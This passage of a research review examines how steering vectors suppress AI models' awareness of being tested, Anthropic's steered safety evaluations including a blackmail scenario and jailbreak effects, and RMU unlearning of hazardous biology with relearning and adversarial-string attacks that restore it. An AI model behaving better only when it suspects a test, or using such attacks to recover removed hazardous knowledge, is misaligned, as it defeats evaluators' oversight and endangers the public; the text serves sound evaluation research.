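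- **Changing behaviour.** Researchers measure how much a model's compliance with harmful requests shifts when the prompt describes them as real, graded or hypothetical.

The six measures form 15 pairs, and only one pair was significantly correlated. Models that were better at recognising transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing changed (a rank correlation of −0.79). Transcript recognition correlated at −0.18 with purpose recognition and −0.11 with the probe results. With 32 to 36 models per pair, a correlation must be about 0.35 in either direction to be significant, so the tests could have missed moderate relationships. Still, six good measures of one ability should have correlated far more strongly.

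A developer who reports that steering suppressed evaluation awareness on one of these measures has therefore shown little about the others. For example, rewriting the prompts lowered Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at saying whether it was under oversight from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a trained probe could still separate the same prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.991).

### Steering Llama at three layers

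Nayan and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding the vector at layers 4, 9 and 15 simultaneously, with strengths of −0.8 and +0.8. Steering at a single layer had changed the AUROC of three other models by at most 0.017. As a control, they added random vectors at the same layers and strengths. The last column of the table shows the result of the suppression formula from the first section, with 0.5 as the chance level.

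| Steering | AUROC on transcripts | Test transcripts called tests | Real conversations called tests | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 78.7% | 67.1% | – |
| Away from awareness (−0.8) | 0.601 | 51.8% | 46.3% | 43% |
| Random vector (−0.8) | 0.608 | 84.9% | 78.6% | 39% |
| Towards awareness (+0.8) | 0.552 | 85.2% | 82.8% | 70% |
| Random vector (+0.8) | 0.685 | 71.0% | 57.5% | −5% |

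(The paper prints the strength in the second and third rows as 0.0, but the results and the caption fit only −0.8.)

The abstract's claim that steering moves the model's behaviour "while random controls do not" is true at +0.8. At −0.8, the direction an evaluator would choose, the random vector reduced the model's ability to recognise tests almost as much as the learned one did. A random vector's sign is arbitrary, so the two control rows amount to tests of two random vectors. One lowered the AUROC by 0.068 and the other raised it by 0.009. The learned vector lowered it by 0.075, barely outside that range, and two random vectors are too few to show how unusual that fall is. The starting score is also uncertain, since the paper's survey of all 37 models gives 0.644 for this model instead of 0.676.

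At −0.8, the learned vector did reduce how often the model answered "test" on test transcripts by about a third, while the random vector made that answer more common. This matters more to an evaluator than the AUROC, because the aim is for the model not to conclude that it is in a test, even if it can still tell test transcripts from real conversations. But the answer also became about a third less common on real conversations, so steering may have just made the model more reluctant to say "yes". Asking it unrelated yes-or-no questions would check this.

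The researchers also measured accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The losses in the table use the formula from the first section, with chance accuracy set at 25% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

| General benchmark | No steering | Away (−0.8) | Loss | Towards (+0.8) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 problems | 84.8% | 82.9% | 2.2% | 81.8% | 3.5% |
| MMLU, 500 questions | 61.4% | 59.8% | 4.4% | 60.2% | 3.3% |

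The loss of 2% to 4%, which Nayan and colleagues call modest, is small compared with the 43% suppression at −0.8, but it is about as large as the suppression specific to the learned vector. The random vector achieved 39%, which leaves only about four percentage points. The loss looks smaller by comparison if the evaluator wanted to suppress the answer "test", which became a third less common on test transcripts.

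The cause of the loss is also unclear. With 500 questions, the MMLU score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so both MMLU drops could be due to chance. The three-point drop on GSM8K is probably real, since it is about two standard errors even without the more precise question-by-question comparison, but it occurred when the researchers pushed the model *towards* thinking that it was in a test. All four scores fell, whichever way the researchers pushed the model, which suggests general damage rather than an effect of losing one inference. Benchmark scores for the random vectors would help settle this, but the researchers give none.

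Steering also changed how the model responded to 200 harmful requests. Steering it towards awareness raised the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it away lowered the share by the same amount. The random vector at +0.8 lowered it by 2.5 points. If this model behaves better when it suspects a test, as evaluators fear, steering should have had the opposite effect.

On a separate set of questions about oversight, steering at +0.8 moved a "discrimination" score from −0.05 to +0.945. Nayan and colleagues describe the steered model as labelling every deployment prompt an evaluation. If the score is a difference between two rates of answering "yes", as it is for the transcripts, a value near 1 means the model answered the two kinds of prompt differently almost every time, so it still told them apart but swapped their labels.

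### Measuring over a range of strengths

Testing a steering vector at only one strength shows little about how it works. A low strength may leave the target inference intact, and a high one may suppress it by damaging the model's general ability. Testing a range of strengths lets researchers look for one that weakens the target inference before general ability declines. At each strength, they also need results for random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers.

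| Strength (invented) | Suppression, learned vector | Suppression, random vectors | Loss, learned vector | Loss, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 35% | 6% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 85% | 80% | 40% | 38% |

A developer who published only the bottom row would claim the strongest suppression, along with a large loss. Nearly all of that suppression comes from damage that any vector would do. At 0.4 the suppression is weaker but almost entirely specific to the target, and the loss is no greater than for a random push. The "random" columns should give the mean and spread over many random vectors, since two pushes in Nayan and colleagues' experiment gave such different results.

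*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) sets a limit on model degradation in advance. It tries strengths of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 and stops once its measure of degradation passes 0.05. If the model is still below the limit at 20, the tests continue in steps of 10 up to 70. This makes vectors easier to compare, because a strength that is harmless with one vector may badly degrade the model with another.

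Heidari and colleagues tested strengths in steps of 0.2, mostly from −1 to +1, at many layers of four models. Qwen3-32B began to return empty answers at 0.8 in some layers. The researchers excluded empty answers from the average score for mentioning a test, which is sensible because an empty answer can't mention anything. A measure of collateral loss, however, should count them as failures. Empty answers are also a late sign of damage, because a model can start making arithmetic mistakes well before it stops producing text.

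Some of the damage comes from parts of the vector that contribute little to its purpose. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) showed this with a vector meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more truthful. In the parts of the model where the risk of damage was highest, the full vector raised a truthfulness score by 8.4 points and lowered a measure of general usefulness by 29.1. When the researchers split the vector in two, one component alone raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered usefulness by only 6.0, so most of the original loss was excess loss. Researchers could split a test-awareness vector in the same way, though its useful and harmful parts might be harder to separate.

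### Not mentioning the test

Many evaluators judge whether a model is aware of being tested by reading what it writes, especially its reasoning before the answer. If steering removes every remark about a test, the model may have stopped representing the test or only stopped mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues compared these two possibilities in six open-weight models (Qwen3-8B and 32B, Olmo3-7B and 32B, Gemma4-31B and Nemotron3-49B).

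The researchers built a probe for each model from 16 pairs of prompts, then tested it on ordinary conversations and questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At its best layer, each model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7, while random probes stayed near 0.5. To measure whether the models expressed awareness of being tested, the researchers collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate the reasoning from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being evaluated). Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the answers scored 0. The models rarely mentioned being tested, even though the probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using their activations.

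The two measures were also only weakly correlated across individual prompts. If the probe's direction drove what the models wrote, the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like should have produced the most remarks about tests. But the strongest correlation in any model, at any layer, was below 0.19. In four of the six models, it was no stronger than the best correlation found with random directions. This is good evidence against using remarks as a stand-in for the representation, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, because all 1,000 prompts came from one benchmark and very few answers contained a remark.

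The measured rate at which models mention a test also depends on the judge's instructions. With a looser scale from 0 to 100, the same judge gave a positive score to 57–67% of answers from the post-trained Olmo models, compared with 3–6% on the original scale. In most of the extra cases, the model was reasoning about an assigned role, such as a store manager deciding what to tell a customer. In a sample of 80 answers that scored 0 on the original scale and at least 75 on the looser one, only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. A developer using the looser scale could therefore report a large drop in how often a model mentions being tested when it has only stopped discussing its role.

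Steering towards awareness made models mention tests more, raising the average rating by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Steering away from awareness did not consistently lower the rating, but there was almost no room for it to fall. Qwen3-8B's rating could drop by at most 0.029, its average before steering. To test suppression, researchers need prompts on which the unsteered model often mentions the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used QwQ-32B, which had more room to fall. Nayan and colleagues report that this model showed awareness in 17.8% of cases without steering, 58.0% when steered towards awareness and 0.8% when steered away from it.

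Even a fall to 0.8% would not show that the distinction has gone from the model's activations. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so at the first steered layer the difference between a test prompt and a deployment prompt stays exactly the same:

(x_test + αv) − (x_deployment + αv) = x_test − x_deployment

Adding a steering vector shifts the activations for every prompt equally toward the "deployment" side, so a new probe trained at the layer where the vector is added would separate the prompts as well as before. An old probe with a fixed threshold could label test prompts as deployment, which would make the distinction appear lost. Directional ablation, which Andy Arditi and colleagues used on refusal, does delete the part of the activations along a direction. Addition can suppress awareness of being tested only through its effect on later layers, so researchers should train new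 probes on those layers after steering.

Larger models may also recognise tests without mentioning them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, though both could tell tests from deployment when asked. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), features linked to evaluation awareness explained a small part of the variation in misaligned behaviour, even among answers that didn't mention a test. Unspoken awareness may therefore influence behaviour somewhat, and evaluators who read only the text would miss it.

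### Steering in developers' safety tests

Anthropic has used this kind of suppression to check its own safety results. When it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representations of evaluation, the model's alignment was still at least comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better. Because this comparison is with earlier models, it doesn't show whether suppression changed Sonnet 4.5's alignment.

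Later models showed small changes, mostly in cooperation with misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibition modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), and had limited effects on other tests. Mowshowitz adds that steering reduced spoken awareness but had little effect on unspoken awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reports similar increases and little change in deception or power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Opus 4.7, inhibition affected deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered the overall effect modest.

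A rise in misuse after steering has at least three possible explanations. One is that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, in which case the steered result is a better guide to real use. Another, which Anthropic raises for Opus 4.6, is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including real misuse, since both judgements depend on noticing that a request is odd or contrived. If so, the model cooperates more because steering has also weakened its ability to recognise misuse, and the unsteered result is the better guide. Mowshowitz remarks that this shouldn't be hard to test. These experiments need a near-neighbour test, such as having the model sort real scam messages from honest ones with and without steering.

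The third explanation is that steering affects safety whatever the vector represents. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) more successful for every behaviour and type of attack it tested. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. According to gentic.news, they found that control vectors with unrelated meanings, such as one about placing things on shelves, could change the rate of blackmail as much as the evaluation vectors did. If unrelated vectors have such large effects, an evaluator can't attribute a change in blackmail to lost awareness without comparing it with the effects of many unrelated vectors. Random vectors may be too weak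 a control here, since most of them correspond to nothing the model uses.

Anthropic's conclusions in the Sonnet 4.5 card are about the model's behavior and don't estimate how much ability it lost. The findings for the later models also describe changes in behavior, and a benchmark score at the same steering strength would make them easier to interpret. This is particularly true for deception, which requires the model to keep track of what someone else knows. If steering impaired that skill, the rate of successful deception might not change even as the model became more inclined to deceive.

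Evaluators can keep the model's abilities intact by changing the test instead of the model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was. Removing instructions that told models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments to make tests harder to recognize. But this approach works only for situations that evaluators can simulate convincingly, and the most dangerous situations may be among the hardest to make plausible.

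## Removing hazardous biology while keeping ordinary biology

When a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model before release, every user gets the altered version, including doctors, biology students and vaccine researchers, so the developer needs to know how much ordinary biology the model also lost.

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues introduced both a test of hazardous knowledge and RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations to remove that knowledge. They used MMLU to check what else RMU had damaged. Researchers still follow their approach of pairing WMDP with MMLU, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

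### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 computer security and 408 chemistry. Li and colleagues divided knowledge into ordinary science, which a model should keep; hazardous knowledge, which it should not have; and a band in between, which consists of precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. WMDP tests only this middle band, because a public test of the hazardous knowledge itself would help the people it is meant to stop.

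The approach relies on the same links between facts that, in Yudkowsky's basement example, make it hard to exclude one fact without affecting others. If hazardous knowledge depends on the middle band, a developer can remove that knowledge without writing it down. But ordinary biology is also linked to the middle band.

Li and colleagues checked whether the public WMDP questions were a good proxy by comparing them with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, though only for multiple-choice questions. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

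### How RMU works

RMU stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It trains a model on two kinds of text at once, with a loss for each:

forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖² over the retain set

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

h_new is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h_old is the same list in the original model. u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout. c sets how far along u the activations are pushed, and α sets the weight of the retain set.

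The forget loss pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value, which later layers can't process. The retain loss keeps the activations for other text where they were. An earlier version of the method pushed the hazardous activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the push and not on its direction, so they switched to a random direction.

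The forget set for biology consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets were very different, because training on similar text tended to restore the unlearned material. As a result, the training included few examples of the biology the model should keep.

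The table gives the results for three open models. The percentages in brackets show how much of its above-chance score each model lost. MT-Bench is a conversation test graded by GPT-4, which scored 9.13 on it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 (84%) | 75.3 → 30.7 (89%) | 74.8 → 34.0 (82%) |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (4%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (3%) |
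| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 (11%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (8%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (2%) |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 (97%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (108%) | 50.0 → 34.3 (63%) |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU was far more precise than the older methods in the comparison. One of them, SCRUB, reduced Zephyr's score by only 51% on WMDP biology and by 21% on MMLU, so most of SCRUB's damage was excess loss. SCRUB also lowered the MT-Bench score to 1.43, which means the model could barely hold a conversation. Little of this damage was visible in the MMLU score because Li and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the model gave to the answer options.

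In virology, however, Zephyr and Yi lost at least as large a share of their scores as they did on the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much here, including introductory virology. They also found that linear probes recovered almost none of the target knowledge, but further training restored the suppressed cybersecurity knowledge in a related model.

### What an average over 57 subjects hides

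Zephyr's score in computer security fell from 65 to 45 because Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous cybersecurity at the same time as hazardous biology. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, that 20-point fall lowers the average by 20/57, or about 0.35 points. The 26.5-point fall in virology lowers it by another 0.46 points. Together, the two subjects would account for about 0.8 of the 1.0 points that Zephyr lost on MMLU.

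Some testing software counts every question equally instead. Virology and computer security then have even less weight, because they make up only 266 of some 14,000 questions, and the two falls lower the average by a little under 0.5 points. With either method, a 3% loss on MMLU doesn't show that the model lost almost all its ability in virology while most other subjects hardly changed.

Noise is again a problem for single subjects, because each has few questions. MMLU has 144 questions on college biology, and Zephyr's drop there is seven answers. Virology has 166 questions, so guessing would give about 41 right answers. Yi got 37, well within the range expected from guessing, so its loss of 108% isn't evidence that the model still identified the right answers and chose others.

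Some of the drop in virology accuracy may also be intended. WMDP has 228 questions on dual-use virology, and some of MMLU's 166 virology questions may also be dual-use. Zephyr answered about 87 of the MMLU questions correctly before unlearning and 43 afterwards, a loss of 44. To tell how much of that loss was intended, reviewers would have to judge which questions test knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Suppose they chose 40. Even if Zephyr had known all 40 answers and could now only guess, it would still get about 10 right, so the intended removal would explain at most about 30 of the lost answers. At least about 14 would be collateral loss.

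Li and colleagues also used RMU to make Zephyr unlearn school and university subjects. MMLU tests these subjects, so its average score must fall if the unlearning works.

| Subject removed | Target score | Closest permitted subject | Share of above-chance score lost there | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics, 34.6 → 29.2 | 56% | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence, 71.3 → 37.0 | 74% | 58.6 → 54.5 |
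| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics, 45.6 → 41.2 | 21% | 58.6 → 55.0 |

The economics target covers two of MMLU's 57 subjects. If all subjects are weighted equally, the 32.9-point fall in economics lowers the average by about 1.2 points, so roughly a third of the 3.6-point drop on MMLU was intended. Zephyr's mathematics score fell by 5.4 points, more than half of its original margin above chance, which was less than ten points. Li and colleagues describe this change as small.

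### One fact, asked in several ways

A hazard score can also overstate forgetting, because a model that fails one form of question may still answer another correctly. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a test that measures both this incomplete forgetting and the loss of knowledge closely related to the target. SUITE's targets are four well-documented subjects outside biology: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

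For each subject, Peleg and colleagues chose 25 facts and wrote three kinds of question about each. For example, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, without naming the shuttle. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no variant gets the model to reveal it.

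The questions about permitted knowledge are just as varied:

- Sixteen tiers move gradually away from the target. The closest asks about the shuttle's earlier flights, and later ones ask about the Columbia disaster, other space missions and other accidents.
- Some questions copy the form of a target question but change the subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- Others reuse a word from the target, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.
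- General-knowledge questions cover unrelated subjects.

To see what older tests had missed, Peleg and colleagues also trained and tested models in the older way, using only direct questions about the target and measuring retention on the same neighbouring questions used in training. They then gave these models the full SUITE test. The table shows results, in per cent, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the Challenger disaster as the target. GradDiff, like NegGrad+, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set.

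| Method | Target facts known, direct questions | Target facts known, direct or indirect | Target facts known, any form | Neighbouring questions used in training | New neighbouring questions | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 16 | 44.9 | 13.6 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 | 76.5 | 20.8 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 0 |

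Indirect questions brought back most of the facts, although RMU had seemed to remove almost everything under the older test. Peleg and colleagues noticed that the RMU model reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the same word in lower case. It had apparently learned to scramble its activations at the name, which would explain why it failed direct questions but handled those that omitted the name.

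NPO shows the opposite error, this time in measuring loss. Its score nearly tripled on the neighbouring questions used in training, because the model had learned the answers. The score fell by two-fifths on new neighbouring questions, a loss that the older test would have recorded as an improvement.

The reverse questions probably overestimate how much knowledge survived. The answer to each is the subject itself, and each test question follows three others about the same subject, so a model could answer "Challenger" without having retained the fact that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. Testing a model that never learned these facts would measure how often this happens. The indirect questions are harder to guess, and their results alone show that RMU's 4% was misleading.

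Training on SUITE's more varied questions greatly improved forgetting for most methods. The share of facts the model could still recall in any form fell from 96% to 12% with NPO but stayed at 100% with RMU. A method's apparent failure can come from its training data as much as from the method itself. But RMU was designed for large bodies of scientific text, so its poor result on 25 facts about one event doesn't show how often it would fail on biology.

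Losses near the target remained but did not show up in MMLU scores. Unlearning all four subjects with GradDiff changed Ministral-3-3B's MMLU score only from 65.3% to 65.6%, but cut its score on the closest tier from 38.7% to 12.0%. Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the target. It left only 3% of the facts recoverable and reduced the closest-tier score to 29.3%. Some of that loss may be unnecessary refusals rather than lost knowledge.

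On WMDP, whether a model appears to have forgotten the material can also depend on which form of its answer is scored. In an attack called Enhanced GCG, a program searches for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that the string restored almost all of the original accuracy when they scored the model by its most probable option letter, but hardly helped when they scored it on the text of the answer.

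Feng and colleagues also point out that such a string might supply knowledge instead of uncovering it. They estimate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than it takes to specify the correct answers that the attack produced. This shows only that the string could hold those answers, since the program had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. More directly, they found that a string fitted to a model trained on the test answers raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

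### The direction of the push

Li and colleagues found that the direction u made little difference to how well RMU suppressed the target. It can make a large difference to everything else. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replaced the random direction with one that stands for a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. They found each direction by training a linear probe to separate two sets of prompts, then trained the model to move its activations on the forget set to

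h_old + c·v

where v is the concept's direction. The forget sets came from WMDP, and the retain set was again Wikitext.

| Model and direction | WMDP | MMLU | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 58.7 | 63.8 | refuses 3.8% of harmless requests |
| Llama-3-8B, random | 34.0 | 62.7 | refuses 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | 31.8 | 62.5 | refuses 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 64.4 | 71.8 | solves 10.1% of GSM8K maths problems |
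| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 58.8 | 69.0 | solves 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, worked examples | 41.6 | 58.7 | solves 47.2% |

The Llama model with the refusal direction refused every harmless request in the test, although it looks successful on WMDP (80% suppression) and MMLU (3% loss). The retain loss used Wikitext, which contains encyclopedia articles and no requests, so it probably did little to preserve how the model responds to requests.

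By contrast, the intervention on Qwen more than quadrupled its score on GSM8K maths problems given without examples. It pushed the model along a direction found by comparing prompts that included five worked examples with prompts that had none. The original Qwen already solved 81.8% of the problems when the prompt included real examples, so the push drew out an ability the model had rather than teaching it any maths. A researcher who used GSM8K as the general benchmark would report that unlearning had made the model much more capable, even though its MMLU score fell by 13 points.

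Even a modest change on MMLU may depend more on the direction used than on the material forgotten. With a random direction, Zephyr scored 25.6% on WMDP and 55.9% on MMLU. With a direction taken from a task about which language a person speaks, it scored 25.5% and 50.6%. The two directions suppressed WMDP performance almost equally, but the language direction removed 23% of the above-chance MMLU score and the random direction only 7%, so at least two-thirds of the larger loss was unnecessary for that suppression.

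The versions of Zephyr that Dang and colleagues pushed in a random direction also varied across experiments, scoring between 52.7% and 56.4% on MMLU with nearly identical WMDP scores. The settings may have differed between experiments, but a gap of one or two points between two unlearning methods means little given that spread.

Dang and colleagues prove that a direction drawn uniformly from all possible directions will almost certainly be unrelated to any given concept. Their proof doesn't cover RMU, because Li and colleagues chose each entry of its direction at random between 0 and 1. No entry is negative, so two such directions have a cosine of about 0.75. RMU therefore pushes a given model in much the same direction every time, and that shared direction may not be neutral.

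### Drawing the boundary

A near-neighbour test for hazardous biology could follow SUITE's plan. The closest tier would cover introductory virology, immunology, vaccination and laboratory safety, the next would cover genetics and general medicine, and the third would cover subjects with no link to disease. The test would also include questions that share only vocabulary with the target, such as questions about computer viruses. Some tasks should require written answers, to catch refusals and gibberish. None of the questions should appear in the retain set.

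The test also has to be large enough to detect a loss. If unlearning changes whether the model is right on a tenth of the questions, each tier needs about 300 questions to give a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point drop in accuracy. MMLU's virology section has slightly more than half that many.

Someone must first decide which biology questions count as hazardous and which as ordinary. Peleg and colleagues observe that the retain set in effect defines the forget set, since nothing else in training marks where forgetting should stop. In Li and colleagues' experiment, experts chose the WMDP questions, but using Wikitext as the retain set left it largely to the training process whether the model kept introductory virology. Developers who filter training data have to draw the same boundary.

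Biosecurity experts are the right people to judge what is dangerous, but others also know what is useful. Li and colleagues included research on viral vectors, which gene therapy depends on, in the knowledge they aimed to remove, because they judged that wide public access to it would bring little benefit and could do harm. A doctor or a biology teacher might disagree. Both groups could label the questions before training begins. Scoring the disputed ones separately would show how the measured loss depends on where the boundary is drawn. Dang and colleagues recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept and have them reviewed before release.

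Li and colleagues propose that developers offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virology researchers, after checking their identity. Approved users would lose nothing, but a student without approval would still get the model that has lost its knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues also built a hazard test for chemistry but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

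## Retraining a model to see whether suppressed knowledge comes back

RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to nearly the level of guessing and lowered its general ability by about 3%. If the model still had the knowledge, that 3% was only the loss from hiding it, and the loss from removing it is still unknown. Researchers can check with a relearning attack, which retrains the model to see whether the knowledge comes back. If the answers return quickly even though the retraining text doesn't contain them, the model probably still had them.

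The attack is a realistic threat as well as a test, because anyone can retrain an open model and some companies let customers fine-tune their closed ones. Let T₂ be the target score after retraining, with T₀ and T₁ still the scores before and after the suppression. The share of the lost score that returns is then:

recovery = (T₂ − T₁) / (T₀ − T₁)

In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues retrained a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, the model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after it. Training on just five samples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. By the suppression formula, which corrects for guessing, suppression fell from 88% to 5%. Most of the knowledge had probably survived unlearning, because five samples of permitted text can't contain the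 answers to more than a thousand questions.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether a model could recover specific words that were missing from the retraining text. They used TOFU, a set of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers first train a model on the whole set and then make it unlearn some of them. Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 unlearn ten authors. They picked one book by each author, set aside everything that mentioned it, and retrained the model on part of what was left. One author had written "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After retraining on text that mentioned only the first book, it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again.

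When the unlearning had been light, the attack recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time, including in a test with Harry Potter text from which the researchers had removed every sentence naming Hermione Granger. Longer unlearning made the attack less successful. On TOFU, its success rate also fell after about 40 steps of retraining, so a tester who checks only at the end could miss a recovery.

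Hu and colleagues also found, in a simplified setting, that retraining on one keyword recovers another more easily when the two are more closely correlated in the training data. The links that make a fact hard to exclude in Yudkowsky's basement example also make it easier to recover by retraining.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) designed a test using facts that carry little or no information about one another, such as strangers' birthdays. After the model unlearns all the facts, testers retrain it on some and test it on the others. If it improves on the others, it can't have worked them out from the facts it was retrained on. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* where retraining on unrelated subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of MMLU's business questions.

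### What retraining can teach by accident

Questions about independent facts can still share patterns that help a model guess the answers. In a multiple-choice set, for example, the right answers may tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. A model can learn this pattern from one group of questions and use it on another.

Feng and colleagues tested whether retraining can raise a model's accuracy even when it has no suppressed knowledge to recover. They used 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU, training Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them and testing it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have already learned about these authors, but its accuracy still rose significantly. In a relearning attack, the same rise would look like forgotten knowledge coming back.

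The researchers attribute the rise to accidental patterns shared by the questions. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at multiple-choice tests. There are ten questions for each author, so unless they kept each author's questions together, some of the training questions may also have revealed facts about authors in the test. Any of these would raise the score of a model that had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

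This objection applies less to Łucki and colleagues' result, because accidental patterns in only five samples would have had to raise the score by more than 32 points, almost to its original level. Training a model that never learned the material on the same five samples would show how much of the rise such patterns could explain.

Prompts can also add information. Feng and colleagues based their estimate that a 100-token string could hold the WMDP biology answers on this comparison, for a model that gets 55% of the questions right:

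needed: 1,300 questions × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

However, the answers to the few questions used to find the string amount to less than 20 bits, so the string can hardly have supplied the other answers, except through a general cue about which options tend to be right. Retraining changes so many parameters that their capacity to store answers isn't a constraint. It can supply only what the retraining text contains, including any cues that the testers haven't noticed.

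The format of the retraining text also affects the result. Feng and colleagues took two models that had unlearned hazardous biology, one from multiple-choice questions using NPO and the other from research papers using RMU, and retrained each on permitted material in both formats. The knowledge tended to return after fewer samples when the retraining format matched the unlearning format. A tester who doesn't know which format the developer used may therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains.

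The scoring method can also change the conclusion. When Feng and colleagues scored the models by their most probable option letter, retraining brought accuracy on hazardous biology back to about its original level. When they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, retraining did not restore accuracy to that level, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Similarly, the 100-token string produced 53.9% accuracy by letter but only 26.3% in written answers. A model may regain the ability to choose the right letter without regaining the ability to state the answer. Written answers are the more relevant measure for a developer worried about people asking for instructions.

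Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information an attack can add, and that they report results in several formats. They also suggest a measure that leaves little room for the added prompt to supply the answer itself. It divides the length of the answer by the length of the shortest added prompt that makes the model produce it. For example, the ratio is 2 if a four-token answer needs only two added tokens. The table shows the median ratio for Zephyr-7B on WMDP questions. Neither unlearned model had been trained to forget the chemistry.

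| Median ratio, answer to prompt | Original | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.57 |

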